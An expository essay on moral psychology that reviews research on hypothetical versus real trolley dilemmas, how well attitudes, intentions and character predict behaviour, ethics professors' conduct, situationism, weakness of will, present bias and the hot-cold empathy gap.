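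It is unclear how many students believed the shocks were real. In the debriefing, they said they had been 55% certain, on average, that none would come. They had just watched the timer run out without a shock, which may have inflated this figure. Most also reported feeling very uncomfortable as they decided, and the results were much the same without the most sceptical students. Even so, someone who half expects nothing to happen faces a somewhat different dilemma from the one the other group read about.

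The gap was in the opposite direction in a study involving a different harm. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, recruited British and Chinese participants at the University of Leicester, who read short biographies of children in a Ugandan orphanage and learned that the researchers had set aside enough money to buy each child a meal. A ball then rolled across the screen towards photos of five children, who would lose their meals if it hit them. Participants had 11 seconds to click a switch that would send the ball towards one other child instead. The researchers deceived nobody and adjusted their donation to match participants' choices. In a second experiment, other participants read a description of the task and said whether they would click.

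| Harm | Participants | Said they would redirect it | Redirected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to mice | Students in Belgium | 66% | 84% |
| Loss of a meal | British | 91% | 80% |
| Loss of a meal | Chinese | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and colleagues do not describe assigning students at random to the real or imagined version, and Gold and colleagues compared two separate experiments. In the real meals task, anyone who had not clicked within 11 seconds counted as refusing, while those who read about it could take as long as they liked. The Chinese participants did the real task in English but read the description in Chinese. With samples of 45 and 55, chance could easily have produced the British gap. The Chinese gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but the change of language could have affected it.

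Gold and colleagues suggest that taking a meal from a child may be harder than imagining doing so. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets argue that the two tasks involve different kinds of harm. The button would have hurt an animal in the same room, whereas the switch withdrew a meal that the experiment itself would have given, weeks later, to a child on another continent. Whatever participants chose, the children ended up with more food than they would have had without the experiment.

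In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) point out another difference, that one study put mice at risk and the other put people at risk. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right, but they rule out a simple correction for hypothetical answers. A researcher who used the mouse study to adjust the British answers about meals would have raised a figure that was already too high.

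### Predicting what a particular person will do

The students in Ghent had read ten hypothetical dilemmas one or two weeks before they saw the mice. They rated how appropriate it would be to harm one person to save several, from 1 (absolutely inappropriate) to 5 (absolutely appropriate). Bostyn and colleagues tested whether these ratings predicted who would press the button.

They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of pressing are the chance that a student presses divided by the chance that she does not. The odds ratio here is the number by which those odds are multiplied for each extra point on the rating scale. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the ratings do not predict whether a student presses.

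- **Imagined mice:** The odds ratio was 2.14. If a student has a 66% chance of saying she would press, one more point raises it to about 81%.
- **Real mice:** The odds ratio was 1.35. If a student has an 84% chance of pressing, one more point raises it to about 88%.

Only the result for the imagined mice was statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior".

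Evans and Brandt (2019) disputed this in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*. They tested whether the ratings predicted imagined choices better than real ones and found no significant difference. A significant result and a nonsignificant one may not differ reliably from each other. Here, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real mice, which includes both 1, meaning no link, and the 2.14 found for the imagined mice.

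Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, objected to how the original analysis used the ratings. The students had separately rated how appropriate it would be to harm the one person and how appropriate it would be not to. Plunkett and Greene subtracted the second rating from the first, since a choice depends on how the options compare. The odds ratio for the real mice was then 1.56, and the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

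They also recalculated the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Bostyn and colleagues had found that the data favoured "no link" by a factor of 5.61. With the new scores the factor was 0.95, so the data favoured neither hypothesis.

In their reply, Bostyn and Roets accept that the study was too small to show that hypothetical answers predict imagined choices better than they predict real ones. They reject the subtraction, partly because it gives the same score to a student who finds both options acceptable and one who finds both appalling. They also argue that any link with real conduct is too small to matter much. The data seem too imprecise to support that, because only about 30 students refused to press the button, which left little variation in conduct for the ratings to predict.

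The ratings did predict how students experienced the choice. Those who had approved more of harming one to save several pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it.

Plunkett and Greene object more broadly that psychologists designed trolley cases to study processes that most people share, such as whatever leads them to accept pulling a lever but reject pushing a man, and not to predict who will do what. On this view, complaining that the cases cannot predict conduct is like complaining that an optical illusion cannot measure eyesight. This is a fair defence of the cases as tools for psychologists, but it does not help anyone who wants to treat a person's answers as a guide to how she would act.

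A later preprint, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, gives a better test of prediction, with 794 participants across two studies and real shocks to people. Bostyn describes the procedure in the essay *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas. Two weeks later they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third, looked them in the eye and pressed a button on their shoulder.

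In the latest version of the preprint, answers to the hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. Bostyn describes the link as "only very modest" in the essay, but the preprint is the better guide. Neither the participants' distance from the people they might hurt nor those people's gender significantly affected the participants' choices.

After watching the shocks, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain fairly. One told the researchers, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Others had reasons besides the number of victims. One participant thought the pair were better off because they had each other, while the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone.

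Switching in the shock study differs from the instability in the kidney study, where people changed their answers about the same two patients although nothing had happened to either. In the shock study, somebody had already been hurt before the second choice, so a participant who believes in taking turns has to switch to follow her principle. A researcher who only counted switches would still record her as inconsistent.

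The other two thirds made the same choice twice, but the first choice may still be a poor predictor of the second. If 80% of people redirected the shock in each round, and nobody's second choice depended on their first, 68% (0.8² + 0.2²) would still make the same choice twice.

### Calling an act right and doing it

The mouse study compared what some students said they would do with what others did. Colman and colleagues also point out that the researchers never asked students whether pressing the button was right. In most research on sacrificial dilemmas, participants give a moral judgement instead of a prediction, and a person can accurately predict her own conduct without approving of it.

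Of the 55 British participants who read about the Ugandan children, 17 said it would be morally wrong to click the switch, but only five said they would not click it. At least 12 participants therefore expected to do something they considered morally wrong.

Judgement and conduct matched more closely in the real version of the task than in the imagined one. Leaving out people who gave a neutral rating, 70% of the British participants and 48% of the Chinese participants thought that switching was right, close to the 80% and 49% who had switched. However, participants rated the choice after acting and may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had done, just as people come to like a holiday destination more after choosing it. Gold and colleagues doubt this, because so many people in the imagined version were willing to click and still called it wrong. But those people had less to justify,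 because they had not taken a meal from anyone.

In a further experiment, reported in *Do as I say, don't do as I do* (2015), Gold, Pulford and Colman compared two ways of saving the five meals. Some participants could click the switch, while others could drag the photo of the single child into the path of the ball, as in the footbridge case. More people judged it permissible to click than to drag, but there was no significant difference in how often people did each. As the researchers acknowledge, this does not prove that the method had no effect on conduct. People's judgements of how right it was to act were also related to whether they acted. But the distinction between harming someone as a means and as a side effect showed up more clearly in people's judgements than in their actions.

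The 2015 study also found that people who only watched thought it more right to act than the people who had to decide did. Gold and colleagues suggest that participants saw something discreditable in taking a child's meal even when it was the right thing to do, and that they also had non-moral reasons for and against acting.

The explanations people gave in the earlier study fit this suggestion. Thirteen of the British participants said they would not pull the lever to save five railway workers if doing so would kill one. Six of them mentioned responsibility, including one who did not want to be responsible for someone's death. Several Chinese participants said they had no right to make such a decision. These are objections to being the person who pulls the lever, and someone who raises them could still agree that it would be better for one worker to die than five.

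## How well do attitudes, values and character predict conduct?

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common, and he expected hotels and restaurants to turn them away, but only one of the 251 they visited did. Six months later he wrote to each place to ask whether it would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

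Psychologists have often cited LaPiere's 1934 report as evidence that attitudes do not guide conduct, but it doesn't really show this. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, note the objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. They also think the letter asked about an intention rather than an attitude. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere was really criticizing the questionnaire. He saw an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way and warned that written answers might not measure it.

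Stephen Corey ran a better study in 1937 because he observed the same people he had questioned. He measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes had almost no correlation with how much they cheated.

In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed at least 45 studies of this kind and concluded that correlations between attitudes and conduct were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". He doubted that people had stable underlying attitudes.

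### General attitudes and single acts

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied that most of these studies had compared a general attitude with a single act. For example, researchers had measured white Americans' attitudes to black Americans, then recorded whether the same people signed a petition about library hours after watching a black person sign it. Many things besides racial attitudes affect whether someone signs such a petition.

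People with the same attitude may also express it differently. Ruth and her neighbour could care equally about animals, but Ruth might give up meat while her neighbour eats it and spends every Saturday at a dog shelter. A researcher who recorded only what they ate would conclude that the neighbour's attitude had no effect on her conduct.

Under Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility, the measure of attitude should match the measure of conduct in four respects: the action, its target, the context and the time. To predict whether Ruth will order the lamb at this restaurant tonight, a researcher should ask what she thinks of ordering it there tonight. Ajzen and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis by Stephen Kraus that included eight studies comparing general attitudes with attitudes to a specific act. Attitudes to the act correlated with the act at .54, and general attitudes at only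 .13.

The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because such a specific question comes close to asking people what they plan to do. In one study, women's attitudes to breastfeeding, measured late in pregnancy, correlated at .67 with how they fed their babies in the first six weeks. Many of the women had probably already decided when they were asked. The result shows that people often carry out their plans, but it provides little evidence of how much their broader values affected those plans.

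### Adding up many acts

A general attitude should do better at predicting a general pattern of conduct. Suppose an attitude correlates at .20 with each of many acts, and any two of the acts correlate with each other at .10. If a researcher puts the acts on a common scale and adds up n of them, the correlation between the attitude and the total is:

correlation = .20n / √(n + .10n(n − 1))

- **1 act:** .20 / √1 = .20
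- **10 acts:** 2 / √19 = .46
- **100 acts:** 20 / √1,090 = .61

The attitude has the same weak relation to each act, but it pushes every act in the same direction. Influences such as mood, money and company push some acts one way and some the other, so they partly cancel out when the acts are added together.

In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitudes to religion and which of 100 religious acts they had done. The attitudes were mostly poor predictors of single acts, but correlated at between .61 and .71 with the total number of acts each person had done. People reported their own conduct, however, so anyone who wanted to seem devout could have exaggerated both this and their attitudes. Ajzen and colleagues report similar results for environmental protection and abortion activism.

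Attitudes also predict conduct better when people have a personal stake in the outcome. In a 1982 study, students gave their views on a proposed compulsory exam and could then sign a petition against it, volunteer for the campaign and pledge hours of help. The correlation between their attitudes and each act was between .34 and .43, and the correlation with all three combined was .60. Among the third of students with the most at stake, the correlation with the combined measure was .82.

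Adding up acts therefore answers Wicker's doubt about whether people have stable attitudes, but it does not help the restaurant manager predict what Ruth will order tonight.

### How large the correlations are

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) cites recent meta-analyses in which the average correlation between general attitudes and behaviour was as low as .14 and as high as .39. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, a meta-analysis of 1,001 results, included attitudes to particular acts as well as to issues and social groups. The average correlation was .41 when an act was of average difficulty and people felt average pressure to do it, and .30 when both difficulty and pressure were one standard deviation higher. This makes sense, since people who feel strong pressure to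 do something will often do it whether they like it or not.

Some psychologists suspected that people were hiding their real attitudes, especially about race, so they developed tests that measure how quickly someone pairs a group with pleasant or unpleasant words. These tests are harder to fake than a questionnaire. In a 2013 meta-analysis by Frederick Oswald and colleagues, scores on them had a correlation of only .14 with conduct towards racial and ethnic groups, compared with .19 for answers to direct questions.

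Some of the ten basic values predict behavior better than others. Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz reported in 2003 that people who valued stimulation or tradition were much more likely to act accordingly. The relation was weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social pressure might explain the difference. Most people help their friends and follow the rules at work, even if they do not rate benevolence or conformity highly.

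Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) conclude that moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are, predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures do. In *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, they pooled 111 studies and found an average correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. The correlation was about the same for helping others, behaving ethically and avoiding antisocial behaviour.

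Intentions do considerably better. A 2002 analysis by Paschal Sheeran, which combined earlier meta-analyses, put the average correlation between intention and conduct at .53.

A correlation is easier to judge as a bet about two people. Suppose we know only that Ruth scores higher than Daniel on some measure, and bet that she will also score higher on the related conduct. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the chance of winning is:

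½ + arcsin(r) / π

| Measure | Correlation with conduct | Chance of being right about two people |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude, single act | .13 | 54% |
| Moral identity | .22 | 57% |
| Attitudes of all kinds, average pressure and difficulty | .41 | 63% |
| Intention | .53 | 68% |
| Attitude to the act itself, single act | .54 | 68% |

Someone who bet on the person with the stronger moral identity would win 57 bets in every hundred, compared with 50 for someone who tossed a coin. These figures come from different sets of studies, so small differences between the rows mean little.

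Intentions predict inaction better than action. According to Ajzen and colleagues, people who do not intend to use condoms, attend a cancer screening or exercise rarely do so, but between 26% and 57% of people who intend to do these things do not follow through. Intentions also change with time. In one analysis of research on condom use, the correlation between intention and use was .60 when researchers checked after a month and .12 when they checked after a year. In another study, students were asked twice before the winter vacation how much they intended to study over it. Intention and actual studying had a correlation of .58 among students whose intentions had stayed fairly stable between the two questions, and .08 among the others.

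### The effect of changing an intention

None of these correlations shows how people would behave if someone changed their attitudes or intentions. A woman who has run every morning for ten years intends to run tomorrow and probably will. Her neighbour might form the same intention after a talk about heart disease and then not run.

Albarracín and colleagues report that people who know more about finance tend to manage their money better, with a correlation of .29. But the correlation is only .09 in studies that measured knowledge before conduct. People may learn about pensions because they already have one. Programmes that teach facts have a negligible effect on people's conduct, in fields as different as vaccination and climate change.

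To test whether intentions cause conduct, researchers can randomly assign some people to a programme that strengthens their intentions and compare what the two groups do. Thomas Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 such experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). On average, the programmes strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed conduct by only 0.36. The average person in a programme had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64%.

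Sheeran and Webb cite this result in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* when they warn that a good predictor of conduct may not be a good way to change it. The warning is sound, but the 2006 figures do not illustrate it very well. If the whole correlation of .53 came from intentions causing conduct, a rise of 0.66 in intention would produce a rise of about 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35 in conduct, which is almost exactly what the experiments found. The match may be partly coincidence, because Webb and Sheeran included only experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions, and a programme that strengthens intentions may also teach people skills or remind them to act.

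The results for exercise are more discouraging. McDermott (2016) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Ryan Rhodes and Lira Dickau, in which programmes strengthened intentions to exercise by 0.45 standard deviations but increased exercise by only 0.15. The same calculation would have predicted about 0.24.

Changing people's attitudes may also help to change their behaviour. In *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, a later meta-analysis, experiments that improved people's attitudes to a healthy behaviour changed that behaviour by 0.38 standard deviations, and those that increased people's confidence that they could do it changed it by 0.47. Albarracín and colleagues also found that programmes aimed at attitudes to a particular behaviour had more effect than those aimed at general attitudes, which is consistent with the principle of compatibility.

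### Ethics professors at dinner

Wicker's critics could say that most people in his studies had never thought hard about the attitudes they reported. Professors of ethics think about such matters for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could check the answers against direct evidence of what people had done.

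The largest gap between opinion and conduct concerned meat. The researchers asked the professors whether regularly eating the meat of mammals, such as beef and pork, was morally bad, and whether they had eaten any at their previous evening meal. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2013), a blog post about the study, gives the figures.

| Group | Thought regularly eating mammals was bad | Ate a mammal at their last evening meal |
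|---|---|---|
| Ethics professors | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other departments | 19% | 45% |

The ethicists and the professors outside philosophy differed by 41 percentage points in opinion but by only eight in conduct, and the difference in conduct was not statistically significant.

One dinner is a poor test of one person's habits, but chance variation mostly averages out over 198 dinners. If ethicists ate half as much meat as their colleagues, the difference should be visible in the figures. A smaller difference remains possible, because with groups of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from ethicists eating meat about 18 percentage points less often than professors outside philosophy to two points more often.

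The other results were similar. Ethicists held somewhat stricter views overall, but they did not behave significantly better than both of the other groups on any issue. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), an earlier version of the paper, adds that ethicists lived up to their own views more than others did on some issues but not on others. Their views and conduct matched most closely on voting and least closely on charity. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, an overview of their research, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists behave on average much like other professors.

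Schonegger (2019) repeated the survey with professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on most issues, but they disapproved more strongly of eating meat and reported eating less of it. The best-known result from the American survey may therefore not hold for ethicists everywhere, although the conduct in the German-speaking survey was self-reported.

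These surveys count against the idea that years of moral reflection make people noticeably better behaved than their colleagues. They cannot show whether studying ethics changes anyone, because people who become ethicists may already differ from other academics and might have behaved worse without the training.

### The case against character

Some philosophers drew a broader conclusion from findings like Corey's, that ordinary talk about character is largely mistaken. Situationism is the view that features of the situation explain conduct better than general traits of character do. Gilbert Harman defended it in a 1999 paper and John Doris in *Lack of Character* (2002). Both directed it against virtue ethics, the approach to ethics that starts from traits such as honesty and compassion instead of rules or consequences. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

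1. A person with a virtue such as honesty acts honestly in many different situations, including some that make it hard.
2. If most people had traits of this kind, what a person did in one situation would be a good guide to what she did in another, and trivial changes to a situation would make little difference.
3. In experiments, one act is a poor guide to another, and trivial changes make a large difference.
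4. So most people do not have traits of this kind.
5. Virtue ethics explains and guides conduct by appealing to such traits, so it relies on a mistaken psychology.

Doris allows that people have narrower traits. A student might reliably refuse to copy in exams and just as reliably keep the extra change when a cashier makes a mistake. Harman went further and doubted that there are character traits in the ordinary sense. He thought people believe in them because they habitually overlook how much situations affect behavior.

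### What the experiments found

The evidence that one act poorly predicts another comes mainly from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who in the 1920s gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home, in games and in athletic contests. Few children were consistently honest or dishonest, and the average correlation between one kind of test and another was only .23.

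That figure is about what Wicker found for attitudes, and it also rises when acts are added up. If every pair of tests correlates at .23, children's totals over ten tests will correlate with their totals over ten others at (10 × .23) / (1 + 9 × .23) = .75. A teacher would therefore learn much more about a child's honesty by watching her all year than by watching her on one occasion.

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan objected in 2002 that the researchers had decided for the children which acts counted as dishonest. A child who pockets a coin left in a puzzle box may sincerely believe that she is entitled to keep what she finds. If so, her conduct may be consistent by her own standards even if it is inconsistent by the researchers'.

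One trivial influence on conduct is being in a hurry, which John Darley and Daniel Batson studied in 1973. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Help was offered by 5 of the 8 students who had been told they had time to spare, 10 of the 22 who had been told they were due straight away, and 1 of the 10 who had been told they were already late.

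Of the 40 students, 19 were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. Ten of them helped, compared with six of the 21 who were going to talk about jobs. This difference of 24 percentage points would matter a great deal if it were real, but it was not statistically significant. The study had too few students to show that the parable made no difference, although people often retell it as proof of that.

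Being late may not be trivial, either. The students had promised to help the experimenter, who was waiting for them, so some may have felt torn between two obligations. That would not excuse walking past a sick man, but it would make their conduct look less arbitrary.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but participants were not supposed to know this. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In other versions, the share was 40% when the victim sat in the same room, 30% when the participant had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate, about 20% when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and 10% when two other supposed participants refused to go on.

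*Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts* (Vives and Caspar, 2025) describes a 2010 French television version of Milgram's obedience experiment. With the presenter on stage, 81% of the contestants gave the final shock. When the presenter left, 25% did. Many of those who refused cited their values or experiences, such as compassion or opposition to Nazism. People may invent such explanations afterwards, but something must distinguish those who refused from those who obeyed under the same conditions. Vives and Caspar conclude that both the situation and the person affect what people do.

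Milgram's results are strong evidence that many decent people will do terrible things under pressure. They are weaker evidence that trivial influences can change how people act, because an authority insisting that the experiment must continue is not a trivial influence.

The study that best fits that claim is also the least reliable. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones in shopping centres. As each caller left, a woman walking ahead dropped a folder of papers. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

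Philosophers cited this result widely because finding ten cents is not a good reason to be kind, but other researchers had trouble repeating it. Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy found no effect in 1974. Levin and Isen reported in 1975 that people who found a dime were more likely to post a stamped letter left in the phone booth, but James Weyant and Russell Clark found no such effect in 1977. A good mood may make people somewhat more helpful, but given this evidence, an increase from 4% to 88% from finding a dime is not credible.

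### What remains of character

Situations do not generally predict conduct much better than traits do. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted several famous situational effects, including those from Milgram's experiments and the seminary study, into correlations of about .36 to .42. These are some of the strongest examples in the field. In 2003 F. D. Richard, Charles Bond and Juli Stokes-Zoota summarised some 25,000 studies from a century of social psychology and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of .21, almost the same as the correlation between moral identity and moral conduct.

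Doris could reply that the comparison misses his point. Virtue ethicists say that a compassionate person will stop for a sick man unless she has a serious reason not to, which is a stronger claim than that compassion matters about as much as being in a hurry.

Research on everyday conduct supports a position between these two. In studies the psychologist William Fleeson published in 2001, people reported their behavior several times a day for two or three weeks. The same person could be talkative at lunch and silent by four o'clock, and most people showed nearly the full range of each trait. Yet their averages were almost perfectly stable from one half of the period to the other, so someone who was more talkative than her friends in the first week was also more talkative than them in the second.

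Stable averages in behavior show that people differ in lasting ways, contrary to Harman's more sweeping doubts, but they do not show that anyone is virtuous. A man who tells the truth on seven difficult occasions out of ten, year after year, is predictable on average, but few people would call him honest. The philosopher Christian Miller argues that most people have mixed traits of this sort, which are neither virtues nor vices.

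Many virtue ethicists can accept that most people lack the virtues and still hold that people should try to acquire them. Aristotle thought that full virtue takes long training and good judgement, and that most people fall short of it. He also thought that a virtuous person acts for the right reasons, which an experimenter cannot observe by recording only whether someone stopped to help.

This reply weakens the last step of the situationist argument, but if virtue is rare, it cannot explain much of what ordinary people do. Anyone who trusts a friend to behave well because she is honest or kind will often be relying on a trait she lacks. Doris also asks whether people would do better to put less effort into improving their characters and more into avoiding tempting situations.

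Most of the experiments observed each person only once, so they can't show whether a few people are virtuous. The one late seminarian who stopped to help may have been deeply compassionate, or he may not have minded being late.

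## Why do sincerely held principles fail to govern conduct?

Most of the American ethics professors thought that regularly eating the meat of mammals was bad, but more than a third had eaten it at their last evening meal. Figures like these show how often people act against their own views but don't explain why they do.

Suppose Ruth, who believes that nobody should pay for meat from cruel farms, orders the lamb at a restaurant that buys from one. She may have known as she ordered that the risotto was the better choice. She may have cared more about enjoying the next half hour than she had planned to, or failed to foresee how hungry she would be. She may have persuaded herself that this farm was an exception to her principle. Or the principle may never have had much influence on what she eats, and she may use it only to explain herself to others.

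More than one of these explanations can apply to the same dinner. Which ones apply matters, because a plan that helps someone resist the lamb won't help someone who has already decided that her principle allows it.

### Acting against one's better judgement

Some philosophers have denied that anyone freely does what she believes to be worse. Socrates takes this view in Plato's *Protagoras*, and R. M. Hare defended a version of it in the 1950s. Hare thought that to judge sincerely that one ought to do something is partly to tell oneself to do it, and that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command will obey it if she can. On his view, if Ruth says she ought to have the risotto but orders the lamb, either she could not help it or she did not sincerely think she ought to have the risotto. She may have meant only that most people would say she ought to.

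The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* answers Hare with an example from J. L. Austin. A diner at a college dinner takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert divided into one portion per person. He may be breaking his own principles, but he does not snatch or gobble. People often give in to temptation calmly, so it is hard to believe that they never have a choice.

Donald Davidson agreed in 1970 that such actions happen, and tried to explain why they seem impossible. He thought the trouble came from two plausible principles:

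1. If someone wants to do A more than B, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do A if she intentionally does either of them.
2. If someone judges that A would be better than B, then she wants to do A more than B.

Together the two principles imply that if Ruth judges the risotto better, and believes she is free to order it, she will never intentionally order the lamb instead. Davidson kept both principles but distinguished two kinds of judgement. Ruth might judge that the risotto is better in light of all the reasons she has considered, or she might judge outright that it is better. Similarly, a detective can think that the evidence as a whole points to one suspect without concluding that he did it. The principles apply only to the outright judgement. If Ruth never makes that judgement, she can order the lamb without contradicting herself. She is still irrational, because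 she has not done what she thinks her reasons support.

Michael Bratman objected with the case of Sam, who is drinking wine late at night although he needs a clear head in the morning. A friend assumes Sam must think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to stop, and keeps drinking. Nothing suggests he has failed to reach a conclusion, so if a case like Sam's is possible, at least one of Davidson's principles is false.

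Alfred Mele rejects the second principle. He argues that how strongly a person wants something can be out of proportion to how good she thinks it is, for instance because it is close at hand. This makes Sam's case possible. But if a desire can move people regardless of what they judge best, it becomes harder to tell someone who gives in to it from someone who cannot resist it.

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily, and that philosophers had been discussing the wrong failure. A resolution is an intention that someone forms to withstand desires she expects to have later. Ruth, for example, knows the lamb at a restaurant will tempt her, so she resolves on the bus to order the mushroom risotto. On this account, she is weak-willed if she drops the plan when she smells the lamb, but not if she drops it because the mushrooms have run out.

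Holton's account covers a common kind of lapse that Davidson's leaves out. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) explains Holton's view that temptation often changes what people judge best, and that resolutions help to block the change. By the time the waiter arrives, Ruth may have come to think that one lamb dinner is fine. If she then orders it, she is acting on her current judgement, so she is not weak-willed in Davidson's sense, but she has abandoned her resolution for the kind of reason it was meant to resist.

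Ordinary usage does not clearly favour either side. *What in the world is weakness of will?* concludes from experiments that several factors affect whether people call someone weak-willed. The two failures also tend to occur together.

Both accounts describe a kind of failure without explaining when it will happen. A once-popular answer among psychologists was ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that each effort uses up. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, report that a 2010 meta-analysis of almost 200 studies found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, but that a later analysis correcting for publication bias could not distinguish the effect from zero, and two large replication projects found no effect. People with good self-control may not be better at resisting temptation. The Stanford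 Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that they have formed habits that keep temptation from arising.

### Present bias

One reason a resolution might fail at the table is present bias, which is extra weight on what happens now and which reverses plans when the moment of choice arrives. Economists usually represent it like this:

U = u(x₀) + β × [δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + … + δᵀu(x_T)]

U is the value a person places today on a series of rewards, where x₀ is the reward she gets today, x₁ the one she gets tomorrow, and so on up to day T. The function u gives each reward's value to her when it arrives. The parameter δ discounts rewards a little more for each day of delay, while β discounts everything after today by the same proportion. If β is 1, she has no present bias.

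Suppose β is 0.7, δ is 1, and each reward is worth its face value. She can have 100 on day 30 or 120 on day 31.

| When she chooses | Value of 100 on day 30 | Value of 120 on day 31 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 120 |
| Day 30 | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 100 |

Today both rewards are in the future, so β reduces them equally and she plans to wait. On day 30 the smaller reward is immediate, so β reduces only the larger one and she changes her mind. Ordinary impatience would not make her change her mind. If β were 1 and δ were 0.8, the extra day would always make the 120 worth 96% as much to her as the 100, so she would plan to take the 100 and would do so.

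The average person seems much less biased than this. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β from experiments in which people divided money or work between two dates. The average was about 0.95. It was between 0.98 and 0.99 for money, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for work, which usually meant tedious tasks. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated that β was close to 1 for money and between 0.90 and 0.93 for work. However, one of their methods gave an estimate close to 1 for work as well, and the work figures come from only nine studies.

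If β is 0.9, the 120 is still worth 108 on day 30, so the person in the example would stick to her plan. She would reverse it only if the later reward were less than about 11% larger than the earlier one. Present bias of average size therefore reverses only close decisions, although some people may be far more biased than average.

Experiments with money may find less present bias than experiments with boring tasks because people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, but have to do a task when it is due. Small delays in payment may also hide present bias. *How Soon is Now?* describes an experiment in Kenya in which 494 participants received same-day payments either straight after the session or at the end of the business day. They showed present bias only when the money came straight away.

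Present bias is a natural explanation for broken plans to save, study or exercise, which require a sacrifice now and benefit the person later. It fits moral principles less well. Ruth's principle protects animals rather than her own future, so the formula applies only if we treat her concern for them as a delayed reward.

### Hunger, pain and fear

People may also break their principles because they did not foresee the state they would be in. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the hot-cold empathy gap. When people are calm and comfortable, they underestimate how much hunger, pain, fear or desire will affect what they do. When they are in one of these states, they find it hard to imagine wanting anything else.

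Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested this in 1998 by asking office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose when they were likely to be hungry, others when they had recently eaten. The researchers also varied whether the snack would arrive at a time of day when people are likely to be hungry. The table shows the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar.

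| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due after eating |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after eating | 56% | 26% |

The workers partly foresaw their later hunger, since they chose more unhealthy snacks for times when they expected to be hungry. But their hunger while choosing also affected their choices, even though it would pass long before the snack arrived. Present bias cannot explain this, because every snack was a week away.

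Pain can have a similar effect. In a 1984 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked 18 women about anaesthesia before, during and after childbirth. A month beforehand and in early labour, they tended to want to avoid it. During active labour they shifted towards avoiding pain, and a month after the birth they had shifted back. The women may have temporarily lost sight of what they wanted, or they may have learned how bad the pain was and later forgotten.

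The evidence is thinner for moral conduct. In a 2006 study by Dan Ariely and Loewenstein, male students reported more willingness to do several morally dubious things to get sex when they were aroused. But there were only 35 of them, and they were predicting what they would do. The shock-for-money study recorded real choices, and its results may reflect the same failure of foresight.

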